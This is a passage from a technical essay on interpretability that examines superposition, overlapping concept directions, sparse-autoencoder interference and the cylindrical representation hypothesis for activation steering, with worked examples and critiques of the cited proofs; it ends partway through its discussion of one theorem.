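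These estimates assume that signs are random, which may not hold for related concepts. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) criticises the usual practice of measuring interference from angles alone, because interference also depends on which concepts are active together.

### Storing a concept and reading it

If all 20,480 concepts varied independently and equally on every input, even the best linear readout would leave at least 90% of their variance unexplained on average, according to a bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning only a few concepts are active at once.

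Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a sparse network needs and distinguish two requirements that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation requires the activation to be Elhage's weighted sum of concept directions a₁, …, aₘ, with strengths z₁, …, zₘ as the weights.

Linear accessibility requires every concept *i* to have a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation differs from the concept's strength zᵢ by less than ε. The same probes must work for every input with at most *k* active concepts, whose strengths lie between −1 and 1.

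With *m* for the number of concepts and *d* for the number of dimensions, Garg and colleagues state these bounds:

| Method of reading | Bound on the dimensions |
|---|---|
| Any method, including non-linear ones | d = O(k log(m/k)) suffices |
| Linear probes | d = O_ε(k² log m) suffices |
| Linear probes | d = Ω_ε((k²/log k) log(m/k)) is required |

O means "at most a constant times" and Ω means "at least a constant times". The subscript ε means the constant depends on the tolerance. The first bound is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The last bound holds only when ε > k^(3/2)√5/√m. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of *k* for linear reading, but only in proportion to *k* for the best non-linear methods. In both cases it grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, so for a fixed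 *k*, a layer can store exponentially more concepts than it has dimensions.

The proof that *k*² log *m* dimensions suffice uses random directions, with each concept's own direction as its probe. With enough dimensions, all the cosines between different directions are likely to be below ε/*k*, so *k* active concepts produce cross-talk below ε. The lower bound holds because, with too few dimensions, some probe responds noticeably to at least 2*k* other concepts. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign, so activating those *k* concepts together shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

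For 20,480 concepts, 2,048 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.5, the constants in the random-direction proof's inequality limit its guarantee to at most three active concepts. The earlier estimate gave typical cross-talk of only 0.2 with 100 active concepts. The guarantee allows fewer because it covers every possible combination, including those in which all the cross-talk has the same sign.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for a fixed set of active concepts, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. Vompa argues that networks typically operate under these conditions. If so, the quadratic requirement does not predict well how probes perform on ordinary text, though it would still apply when an adversary can choose the worst combination of concepts.

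Non-linear reading can exploit sparsity. With the three directions at 120 degrees, if only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a standard neural network function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. But if all three concepts are active at strength 1, their directions add up to zero. The activation is then the same as when no concept is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

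Linear accessibility also does not require the storage directions a₁, a₂, … to be nearly orthogonal. The probe bᵢ for concept *i* picks up cross-talk from concept *j* in proportion to bᵢ·aⱼ, so only this product must be small. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding the same long vector to every storage direction and choosing probes whose dot product with that vector is close to zero. All the storage directions then point almost the same way, but the probes still read every concept accurately. A large cosine between two steering vectors therefore does not prove that the concepts interfere. This construction needs long vectors. If all storage and probe vectors have length 1, the angles between storage directions must approach 90° as the permitted error approaches zero.

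### Side effects in a linear model

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show what overlap does to steering. Let the target concept have the direction a_c = (0.6, 0.8), and let two other concepts have the directions a₁ = (0.6, −0.8) and a₂ = (1, 0). All three have length 1, and we read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. Adding a_c changes the readings by

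- a_c·a_c = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the target
- a_c·a₁ = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 for the first other concept
- a_c·a₂ = 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 for the second other concept

A researcher who wants to raise the target's reading by 1 can choose a different vector, but this only moves the side effect:

| Vector added | Change in target | Change in concept 1 | Change in concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.28 | 0.6 |
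| (0, 1.25) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.83, 0.63) | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

Adding any nonzero vector changes the reading of at least one of the other two concepts, because a₁ and a₂ span the plane and only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. These side effects are completely predictable. Adding *s* times a_c changes the reading of any concept *j* by s(a_c·aⱼ), whatever the original activation was, so doubling *s* doubles every change.

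It can be impossible to tell which mix of concepts is in the original activation, but this doesn't affect the result of steering. For example, an activation of (1.2, 0) could be a_c + a₁ or 1.2a₂. Adding a_c gives (1.8, 0.8) in both cases, and the readings along a_c, a₁ and a₂ become 1.72, 0.44 and 1.8.

Non-linear layers can make the output probabilities hard to calculate from the dot products, but these layers also receive the same activation in both cases. In a purely linear model with known directions, a researcher can calculate the side effects of overlap, so overlap does not make them unpredictable. Gao and colleagues claim that overlap creates sectors of different sensitivity and that the measured vectors do not determine these sectors. Their claim therefore needs a further premise.

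## Overlap measured in toy networks, synthetic data and real models

Researchers can measure overlap exactly only if they know which concepts a network stores. They know this for small networks trained on artificial data but not for real models, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out. In image classifiers and language models they must first estimate the directions, so the overlap they measure partly reflects the estimation method.

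### Toy networks

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of numbers and then rebuild it. Each number is the strength of one artificial concept. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get a shorter activation h, then reads the concepts back with the same matrix, a constant vector b (the bias) and a ReLU:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

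The columns of W are the concept directions, so anyone can calculate the overlaps from the matrix.

Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, the probability that a concept is absent from an input, and made errors on more important concepts count more. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five concepts. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important concepts in orthogonal directions and left out the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

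The pentagon shows how a ReLU suppresses interference. Its five concepts, labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, have directions of length 1. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and the others have a cosine of −0.81. If only A is active, at strength 1, the dot products for A to E are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The bias also lowers the reading for A from 1 to 0.69. Shi and colleagues describe this shrinkage as the drawback of suppressing interference.

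The readout fails when certain concepts are active together. If A and C both have strength 1, the network outputs zero for both and 0.31 for B, which is absent. Such errors are rare when concepts are sparse. If each concept is independently active on 10% of inputs, two or more of the five are active together on only about 8% of inputs.

Later work used the same kind of network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* uses a version with 100 concepts and 20 dimensions, in which superposition again increased with sparsity. It also reports that superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples affect each other in toy networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats all concepts as equally important and counts how many the network effectively stores. Overlap is unavoidable only when this count exceeds the number of dimensions, however many concepts the data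 contains.

### Steering a toy network

The smallest network with superposition stores two concepts in one dimension. Suppose concept A has direction 1 and concept B has direction −1. The activation h is then A's strength minus B's, and the network outputs ReLU(h) for A and ReLU(−h) for B. Shi and colleagues report that this kind of ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the concepts become sparser, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

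We can steer this network towards A by adding 1 to the activation:

| Active concepts | Activation | Output before steering | Output after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | neither | A at 1 |
| A at 1 | 1 | A at 1 | A at 2 |
| B at 1 | −1 | B at 1 | neither |
| both at 1 | 0 | neither | A at 1 |

When only B is active, steering towards A removes B without producing A. Overlap and the ReLU together make the effect depend on the input, unlike in the purely linear model. The activation still determines the result, as it did in that model, so steering has the same effect whether neither concept is active or both are. A researcher who knows the activation and the two directions can calculate every entry in the table, so overlap alone does not make steering unpredictable, even with a non-linear readout.

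A replication published with *Toy Models of Superposition* found another solution for two concepts in one dimension. Without a bias, both weights can settle near 0.71, so the two concepts share one direction even though they are uncorrelated in the data. Each output is then half the sum of the two concepts' strengths. Any steering vector that raises one concept raises the other equally, but this side effect is easy to calculate.

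### Interference depends on which concepts are active together

In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Valérie Costa and Bahareh Tolooshams replace the cosine with a measure that also counts how often and how strongly two concepts are active together. They call it effective interference and apply it to the components of sparse autoencoders. For two components with directions of length 1,

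effective interference = ρ × π × M

- ρ is the cosine between the two directions.
- π is the share of inputs on which both components are active.
- M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

Suppose two components have a cosine of 0.6 but are active together on only one input in a thousand, where the product of their activations averages 4. Their effective interference is 0.6 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.0024. Another pair has a cosine of only 0.05 but is active together on half of all inputs, with the same average product. Its effective interference is 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1, about 40 times as large.

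The formula for effective interference comes from the squared length of a sum, |u + v|² = |u|² + |v|² + 2u·v. Effective interference is the average of u·v for two components u and v. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative values destructive. Constructive interference makes the rebuilt activation longer, which may make it more or less accurate.

Four types of sparse autoencoder were trained on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder had 16,384 components for 768 dimensions, with about 40 components active at a time. By the Welch bound, the typical cosine between components had to be at least 0.035.

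In the most constrained version of each type, the autoencoder has no bias and uses the same vectors of length 1 to read the components and to rebuild the activation. If two components with a cosine of 0.6 are both active at strength 1, the autoencoder reads each as 1.6, as in the earlier example of concepts that occur together, so the rebuilt activation is 60% too long. Training can reduce this error by increasing the angle between the two directions, but only inputs that activate both components have this effect. Costa and Tolooshams proved this for a small training step on one input with two active components, and therefore expected training to separate directions that are often active together without making the whole set orthogonal.

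The experiments matched this prediction. During training, the squared cosines increased overall, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. A researcher who looked only at the cosines would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

Other versions of the autoencoder can correct the readings without separating the directions:

- **A bias** subtracts the average cross-talk that a component receives when it is active.
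- **A gain** multiplies each component's reading by a learned number, such as 1 / 1.6 in the example above.
- **Separate reading vectors** can ignore the directions of other components, even when those directions overlap.

The learned biases and gains were close to the values the theory predicts from the average cross-talk. The average difference was between 0.03 and 0.06 for two of the four types and between 0.11 and 0.15 for the other two. Each component has one bias or gain for all inputs, so neither can cancel the exact cross-talk on every input.

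With separate reading vectors, components that were often and strongly active together tended to have positive cosines with each other, but each one's reading vector barely responded to the other's direction. Garg and colleagues had shown that this is possible in theory. In this version, the positive and negative interactions together amounted to about 40 to 50% of the average squared length of the rebuilt activations, but some cancelled, leaving a net contribution of about 15 to 25%.

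More interference did not mean worse reconstruction. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of components active. The constrained version left 11.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.3% for the version with separate reading vectors. Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns in autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B also showed substantial interference.

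These results describe the autoencoders' components, which may not be the concepts that the language model uses. When Costa and Tolooshams retrained the autoencoders with different random seeds, only 3 to 25% of components, depending on the type, had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The overall patterns were stable, but the interference measured between two particular components may not recur in another run.

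Effective interference is also an average over ordinary text, so it misses unusual combinations that steering can create. Two components that are never active together have no effective interference, whatever the cosine similarity of their directions, but their overlap matters when a researcher adds one component's direction while the other is active. Costa and Tolooshams did not test steering, and they caution that their measure does not establish effects on the model's behaviour.

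### Entangled concepts in image classifiers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, introduced Elements, an artificial dataset of pictures that each contain several shapes. To control which concepts occur together, they choose which colours, shapes, textures and other properties can be combined. They call a concept activation vector for one concept entangled with another if every picture that contains the other concept has a higher dot product with the vector than every picture that does not. For example, a vector trained to detect stripes is entangled with red if it also separates red pictures from the rest.

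Schut trained classifiers on three versions of the dataset and measured the cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle":

| Training data | Cosine between "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Colours, shapes and textures combine freely | no significant correlation |
| Every red shape is a triangle, but triangles can have other colours | mildly positive |
| Every red shape is a triangle and every triangle is red | about as high as between repeated vectors for the same concept |

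The vectors became more similar as the concepts occurred together more often. Vectors for different colours had negative cosines, which fits with a shape having only one colour. A shortage of dimensions cannot explain the differences between the three versions, because only the combinations of properties changed. Schut found similar patterns with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Entanglement also distorted explanations of the classifier. Schut scored each concept using Kim and colleagues' measure, the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the concept vector would raise the class's output. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" should score highly, and that was the result when properties combined freely. When every red shape was a triangle, "red" also scored highly, although colour was not part of the class definition.

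We can see why by splitting the vector for "red" into a part along the vector for "triangle" and a remainder at right angles to it. If both vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5,

effect of "red" = 0.5 × effect of "triangle" + effect of the remainder

Suppose a small step along "triangle" raises the class's output at a rate of 2, while a step along the remainder lowers it at a rate of 0.4. A step along "red" then raises the output at a rate of 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.6. The picture counts as evidence that the class depends on red, even though the part of the vector specific to red lowers the output.

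Schut also writes the score itself as a sum of this kind, but that does not follow. The score is the share of pictures on which the effect is positive, regardless of its size. If both parts had a positive effect on every picture, the sum would give a score of 1.5, but a share cannot exceed 1.

The classifier was about 95% accurate on striped triangles, which Schut takes as a sign that it did not rely on red. This is plausible but not conclusive, because red always indicated a triangle in that version of the data. The classifier could have used red as extra evidence and still recognised triangles of other colours.

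Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem in a skin cancer classifier, where entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable. They list nine earlier studies that could have benefited from checking for entanglement. These experiments show that overlap can mislead a researcher about what a vector represents, but not that the vector's effect is unpredictable, since the score comes from calculating that effect for each picture.

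### Related languages in language models

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured overlap between languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which form 28 pairs. They computed a direction for each pair, such as English to French, by averaging the differences between the output vectors of words and their translations. They added three concepts unrelated to the choice of language, including male to female, and compared all 31 directions using the causal inner product.

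Most directions that had no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen by chance in a space with many dimensions, as critics of the causal inner product had argued, so they focus on the exceptions. These tended to follow known relationships between languages. Directions involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, as expected, since German capitalises its nouns.

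Translation directions that share a language, like verb concepts that share words, would overlap even if the word vectors were random. The English-to-French and English-to-German directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 if the random vectors were all equally long and both lists used the same English words.

Overlap between directions with no language in common is more informative, but shared spelling can also cause it. "Casa" means "house" in both Spanish and Portuguese, and a model has only one output vector for each token. The French-to-Spanish and English-to-Portuguese directions could overlap because both lists contain "casa". Marinov and colleagues accept that spelling and other surface features contribute to the overlap. The size of the overlap matters more than its cause for predicting side effects, because adding a vector that favours "casa" makes that token more likely whichever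 language the researcher intended.

In Wikipedia text, directions involving French or Spanish also clearly separated French passages from Spanish ones. The Italian-to-Portuguese direction separated them less strongly, and the male-to-female direction did not separate them. A researcher could use such measurements to anticipate that an intervention meant for one language will affect a related one.

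Steering had a clearer effect on probabilities than on generated text. When Marinov and colleagues added a language direction to a text's representation, the log-odds of the target words generally rose with steering strength. This is weak evidence about the model, because at the last layer the log-odds formula makes the change proportional to the strength. Control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and how the tokenizer divided words. Inner products between directions do not measure these influences, so the limited control does not show that overlap makes the outcome unpredictable. Testing that claim would require comparing inputs that have the same measured vectors but respond differently to steering.

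## How overlap is said to create regions of different sensitivity

Gao and colleagues presented the cylindrical representation hypothesis to explain why the same steering vector can produce a concept on one input and fail on the next. They argue that each input has its own central axis, which leads towards the target concept, and that a steering vector's effect depends partly on which way it deviates from that axis. They picture a flat disk around the axis in which only certain wedges readily activate the concept (*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026).

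### What the hypothesis keeps and what it drops

Gao and colleagues keep the core of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that every concept has a fixed direction and that concepts combine by addition. They adopt Park and colleagues' definition of a concept and fix the order of its two values, such as male to female, so that its direction has a definite sign. Unlike Park and colleagues, they also allow concepts that no single pair of tokens can express.

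They drop orthogonality, so two concepts can be causally separable and still have overlapping directions.

They also drop the distinction between the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it. Their description of Park and colleagues' version mistakenly reverses the two, assigning detection to the activations and manipulation to the output vectors. The mistake doesn't affect the hypothesis, which uses one direction per concept for both purposes. But in the earlier example of gender and French, a separate steering direction removed the side effect of overlap, and that fix isn't available with only one direction per concept. Losing it matters less when concepts outnumber dimensions, because the fix then fails for most of them anyway.

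The geometry describes an idealised "output representation space". A researcher first chooses how to intervene, for instance by adding a vector at layer 9 to every token of the prompt. Each point in the space then corresponds to a different model output. Concepts still have linear directions in this space. Two interventions that reach the same point therefore give the same output, even if they combine different concepts.

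Nobody can observe this space directly, so Gao and colleagues approximate it with ordinary activations in their experiments. They acknowledge that the hypothesis is a conceptual framework, not a directly verifiable property of models.

### From the difference vector to a central axis

If the two activations behind a difference vector are both weighted sums of concept directions plus the same constant, the constant cancels, leaving

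v_d = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

Here v_d is the difference vector, each a is a concept direction, and each α is the change in that concept's strength between the two activations. The target concept is rarely the only one that changes. For example, asking a model to be polite may also make its reply more formal and longer.

The central axis is the line along v_d. We can split each contribution αᵢaᵢ into a part along this axis and a part at right angles to it, which we can call rᵢ. The parts along the axis add up to v_d. Since v_d has no component at right angles to itself, the other parts must cancel:

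r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = 0

This is the balance condition. If the target concept contributes a push to one side of the axis, the other concepts must together contribute an equal push to the opposite side. Suppose an activation has three numbers and three concepts change:

| Concept | Contribution | Part along the axis | Part at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| polite (the target) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
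| formal | (1, −1, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 2) |
| long | (1, −1, −2) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, −2) |
| sum | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A researcher who measures only the difference vector gets (3, 0, 0), which doesn't show the sideways parts. Gao and colleagues call the structure sample-specific because another input may mix the same concepts in different proportions, which gives it a different difference vector and axis.

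### Is overlap what produces the cylinder?

The balance condition follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any vectors that add up to v_d, including the orthogonal vectors of concepts that do not overlap. For example, if three concepts have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each gains one unit of strength, the difference vector v_d is (1, 1, 1). The parts of the three contributions at right angles to v_d are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). They sum to zero and lie 120 degrees apart in the plane perpendicular to v_d.

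Overlap is also not enough to produce sideways parts. If only the target concept changes, the difference vector points along the target's direction, however much that direction overlaps with others.

The cylindrical geometry arises when several concepts change at once. Gao and colleagues write that "overlapping concept contributions" induce the cylinder, which is correct if the phrase refers to contributions that occur together in one difference vector, but not if it means that concept directions can't be perpendicular. That kind of overlap matters instead for the argument that sectors are unpredictable, which starts from the fact that many mixes of concepts give the same difference vector when there are more concepts than dimensions.

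### The normal plane and the phase

The space at right angles to the axis has one dimension fewer than the activation, which is 2,047 for Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional activations. Gao and colleagues reduce these to two. The first is the direction of the target's right-angle part. The second is the first principal direction of the other concepts' right-angle parts, the direction along which those parts vary most. The two directions span the normal plane.

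In the table above, the target's part lies along the second coordinate. The parts for "formal" and "long" have the same second coordinate but different third coordinates, so the second and third coordinates span the normal plane. At least two concepts besides the target must change for there to be a plane. If only one other concept changed, its part would have to cancel the target's part exactly, so both would lie on the same line.

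Any steering vector then has three components:

steering vector = part along the axis + part in the normal plane + remainder

In three dimensions the remainder is zero, because the axis and the plane fill the whole space. In a real model the remainder can be large. It contains everything at right angles to the axis that the two chosen directions don't cover, including changes in other concepts.

The phase is the angle of the in-plane part, like the position of a clock hand. If we measure it from the target's right-angle part, a steering vector deviates from the axis in the same direction as the target at 0° and in the opposite direction at 180°.

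### Why the angle to the axis is not enough

Three possible steering vectors for the "polite" example all have length √10 and make an angle of about 18 degrees with the axis, so a researcher who compared them with the difference vector by cosine would rate them equally good. The table gives the change each vector makes to each concept's reading, calculated as the dot product of the steering vector and the concept's unit vector.

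| Steering vector | Phase | Change in "polite" | Change in "formal" | Change in "long" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0° | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| (3, 0, 1) | 90° | 1.34 | 2.04 | 0.41 |
| (3, −1, 0) | 180° | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The first vector raises the target five times as much as the third. Gao and colleagues therefore predict that at some phases the target concept will appear in the model's text at low steering strength, and at others only at higher strength or not at all.

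An averaged steering vector deviates from each input's axis, as in the earlier example, where the average pointed 27 degrees away from both difference vectors. The phase of this deviation can be favourable for one input and unfavourable for another. On this account, a better average would not remove the problem, because no single vector can lie along every input's axis.

As in the earlier linear examples, these readings depend only on the steering vector and the concept directions, not on the mix of concepts in the difference vector. Inferring sensitivity from them requires a premise about how concepts compete in the output. Gao and colleagues include one in their definition of sectors, under which the target emerges easily when its share of the in-plane push outweighs that of the other concepts. This rule is plausible for a model in which a stronger concept can crowd out a weaker one, but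 it needs separate evidence because the geometry does not imply it.

Whether two vectors are at "the same angle" to the axis also depends on the choice of metric, a difficulty Yao and colleagues raised about cosines in general. Suppose we change coordinates by adding half of the second number in every activation to the first. The difference vector stays at (3, 0, 0), but the steering vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) become (3.5, 1, 0) and (2.5, −1, 0), with angles to the axis of about 16 and 22 degrees. If the later layers compensate for the change, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the two angles are no longer equal. The size of a deviation from the axis therefore has meaning only relative to a metric, and Gao and colleagues' formulas use the ordinary dot product.

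### Two definitions of a sector

To decide which sector a steering vector falls in, Gao and colleagues write its in-plane part w as a combination of the concepts' right-angle parts, each projected onto the plane:

w = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + βₙrₙ

The coefficient β is supposed to express each concept's influence. If the target concept's coefficient exceeds the sum of the others, w lies in the high-sensitivity sector (also called the sensitive sector), and if it is smaller, in the low-sensitivity sector.

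These coefficients are not unique. The parts r₁ to rₙ sum to zero both before and after projection onto the plane, so adding the same number t to every coefficient leaves w unchanged. But this change adds t to the target's side of the comparison and (n − 1)t to the other side.

The steering vector (3, 1, 0) has the in-plane part (1, 0). We can write this as half of the target's part, (2, 0), and none of the others. We can also add 1 to every coefficient:

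| Coefficients (polite, formal, long) | Resulting in-plane part | Target compared with the others | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 > 0 | high sensitivity |
| (1.5, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.5 < 2 | low sensitivity |

The same vector belongs to both sectors, even for the same input and the same mix of concepts. With three or more concepts, a suitable t can put any vector in the plane in either sector. The definition therefore needs a rule for choosing the coefficients before it can divide the plane into regions.

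Gao and colleagues defend a related choice in their appendix. They expand w in the concepts' parts without rescaling them to length 1, so that a concept with a larger contribution counts for more. This is reasonable, but the coefficients are not unique with or without rescaling, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

The appendix also contains a second formula, which the proof about unpredictable sectors uses. There each coefficient is an inner product:

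βᵢ = rᵢ·w = (length of rᵢ) × (length of w) × cos(φ − δᵢ)

φ is the phase of the steering vector and δᵢ is the angle of concept i's part within the plane. These numbers are unique. For the in-plane part (1, 0), they are 2 for "polite" and −1 for each of the other two. They are not coefficients of the expansion, however, since using them as such would give (6, 0) instead of (1, 0). The two formulas define different quantities under the same symbol.

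With inner products, the balance condition simplifies the comparison. The numbers for all concepts add up to (r₁ + … + rₙ)·w, which is zero, so the total for the other concepts is always minus the target's number. The target's number minus that total is therefore

β_target − (−β_target) = 2β_target

The sign depends only on whether the steering vector's in-plane part points within 90 degrees of the target's right-angle part, so the high-sensitivity sector is half of the plane, centred on phase 0°. In the example, (3, 1, 0) is in the middle of the high-sensitivity half, (3, −1, 0) is in the middle of the other half, and (3, 0, 1) is on the boundary.

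This result holds only if each rᵢ in the second formula is a weighted contribution, as in the expansion. The appendix describes them as projections of concept directions. If these directions are unweighted, they need not balance, so the boundary could lie elsewhere. But their sum would then reflect which concepts the researcher includes and not how much each one changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the proportions of the mix determine the sector.

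The inner-product version with weighted contributions is the better definition, since it gives each steering vector one sector and agrees with the intuition that pushing towards the target's own part should help. Choosing the expansion coefficients with the smallest sum of squares also removes the ambiguity. These coefficients also add up to zero, so they too divide the plane into two halves, but the boundary can run at a different angle. In the "polite" example, the two boundaries coincide.

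### Can the size of the in-plane part be predicted?

Gao and colleagues claim an asymmetry. The normal plane can be inferred from difference vectors, they argue, while the sensitive sector within it cannot. Their Theorem 4.1 supports the first half of this claim. It concerns two lengths:

- g is the length of everything in the steering vector at right angles to the axis. A researcher can calculate it from the steering vector and the difference vector.
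- f is the length of the steering vector's part in the normal plane. It is hidden, because the plane depends on unknown concept contributions.

In the theorem, Gao and colleagues present g as a reliable stand-in for f. To prove it, they compute the gradients of g² and f², which are the directions in which changing the steering vector increases each fastest. The inner product of the two gradients is 4f², which is never negative, so they conclude that the two quantities always rise and fall together.

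The calculation is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. A non-negative inner product means that moving the steering vector in the direction that raises g² fastest will not, to a first approximation, lower f². Other changes can raise one and lower the other. By Pythagoras,

g² = f² + (length of the remainder)²

so g is an upper limit on f and nothing more. Suppose the space at right angles to the axis has three dimensions, and the normal plane consists of the first two. Changing the steering vector's right-angle part from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, 2) doubles g, from 1 to about 2.06, but halves f, from 1 to 0.5.

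The proof overlooks this difference because it uses "normal plane" for both a two-dimensional plane and the whole space perpendicular to the axis. It describes the matrix that removes the axis component as a projection onto the normal plane, but that matrix keeps all the remaining dimensions. In a three-dimensional illustration, such as the drawing of a cylinder, the perpendicular space is a plane, but in 2,048 dimensions it has 2,047 dimensions. A random deviation from the axis has on average 2/2,047, or about 0.1%, of its squared length in any given plane within that space, which corresponds to about 3% of its length. Among random deviations with the same g, the in-plane length at the 95th percentile is nearly eight times that at the 5th.

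Steering vectors come from examples of the same target concept, so they may share concept contributions with the input and lie closer to its normal plane than random deviations would. The theorem does not determine how close they lie, so this has to be measured.

Nor does the difference vector determine the plane itself. Add a fourth coordinate to the "polite" example and compare two mixes, each with the same target contribution:

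| | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Second concept | (1, −1, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 2) |
| Third concept | (1, −1, −2, 0) | (1, −1, 0, −2) |
| Difference vector | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Normal plane | second and third coordinates | second and fourth coordinates |

Steering with (3, 0, 1, 0) gives a deviation from the axis of length 1 for both mixes. For mix 1 the whole deviation lies in the normal plane, so f = 1, while for mix 2 none of it does, so f = 0. Both mixes have the same steering vector and the same difference vector, so no formula that uses only these two vectors can give the right value of f for both. Gao and colleagues argue that sectors are hidden because many mixes can share one difference vector, and the normal plane is hidden for the same reason.

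They also argue that the plane is relatively stable because it depends only on which concepts are present, not on their proportions. The two mixes above contain different concepts, so they do not contradict this. But the definition does not guarantee stability even for a fixed set of concepts, because the first principal direction shifts towards whichever concepts change most.

A narrower version of the theorem holds. For one steering vector and one input, halving the whole right-angle part halves both f and g, so a researcher can vary the in-plane part without knowing where the plane is. Gao's claim in the slides is almost this narrow. It describes the strength of the "off-axis push" as the predictable quantity, and that strength is g, which is predictable because it is measured directly.

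### A response from research on AI agents

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares how models respond to steering in ordinary chat and when they work as agents that call tools. Pinto takes the hypothesis as a warning that an average over inputs could be too noisy for this comparison if sensitivity differs from input to input. Pinto notes that Gao and colleagues do not report how large this variation is, and therefore estimated it from new data. Across sixteen combinations of model, behaviour and setting, the variance of the effect between inputs ranged from 0.130 to 0.278.

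These figures show that inputs respond differently, but they do not test the cylinder, because any theory in which steering depends on the input would predict this variation. Pinto is also cautious and cites the hypothesis as evidence about a mechanism, not as proof. The study does not examine how the plane and the sectors are defined.

Pinto's results also qualify the practical advice Gao draws from the hypothesis, that aggregate trends are reliable even though single outcomes are not. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B towards refusing requests, the average response reached its halfway point at a strength of 33.0 in chat but 20.6 in the agent setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the halfway point rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting. Averaging over inputs made the halfway point measurable in each setting, but a researcher could not have used the value from one setting in the other.

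## The proof that sectors cannot be predicted, and whether it holds

Gao and colleagues show in Lemma 4.2 that many mixes of concepts can produce the same difference vector. From this they conclude, in Theorem 4.3, that nobody can predict whether steering will fall in the sensitive sector from the steering vector and the difference vector alone. The lemma is correct, but the proof of the theorem has a gap, and the ways of closing it change what the theorem means.

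### Many mixes, one difference vector

Let A be the matrix whose columns are the *n* concept directions, each with *d* entries. A list of concept weights α produces the difference vector v_d = Aα. According to Lemma 4.2, if *n* is larger than *d*, different lists of weights can produce the same v_d.

The proof uses the null space of A, which is the set of all lists γ with Aγ = 0. The rank of A, the number of linearly independent columns, is at most *d*. The null space therefore has at least n − d dimensions, so it contains lists other than zero. If α₀ produces v_d, then so does α₀ + γ, because

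A(α₀ + γ) = Aα₀ + Aγ = v_d + 0

The three directions from the earlier example of side effects show this in two dimensions. The target's direction is a_c = (0.6, 0.8), and the other concepts' directions are a₁ = (0.6, −0.8) and a₂ = (1, 0). Since a_c + a₁ = 1.2a₂, the list (1, 1, −1.2) is in the null space. Every mix of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, −1.2t) therefore gives the same difference vector, (1.2, 0), for any number t. For 20,480 concepts in 2,048 dimensions, the null space has at least 18,432 dimensions.

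The lemma relies on linear dependence, which is a stronger condition than overlap. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap but are linearly independent, so only one mix of them, one unit of each, gives (1.6, 0.8). A researcher who knows the directions can therefore recover the mix exactly.

### The argument for Theorem 4.3

The theorem is about the net effect of steering within the normal plane, which is the target's push minus the total push of the other concepts. A positive net effect puts the steering vector in the high-sensitivity sector. Gao and colleagues claim that no function of the steering vector and the difference vector has the same sign as the net effect for every possible mix. Their proof has four steps:

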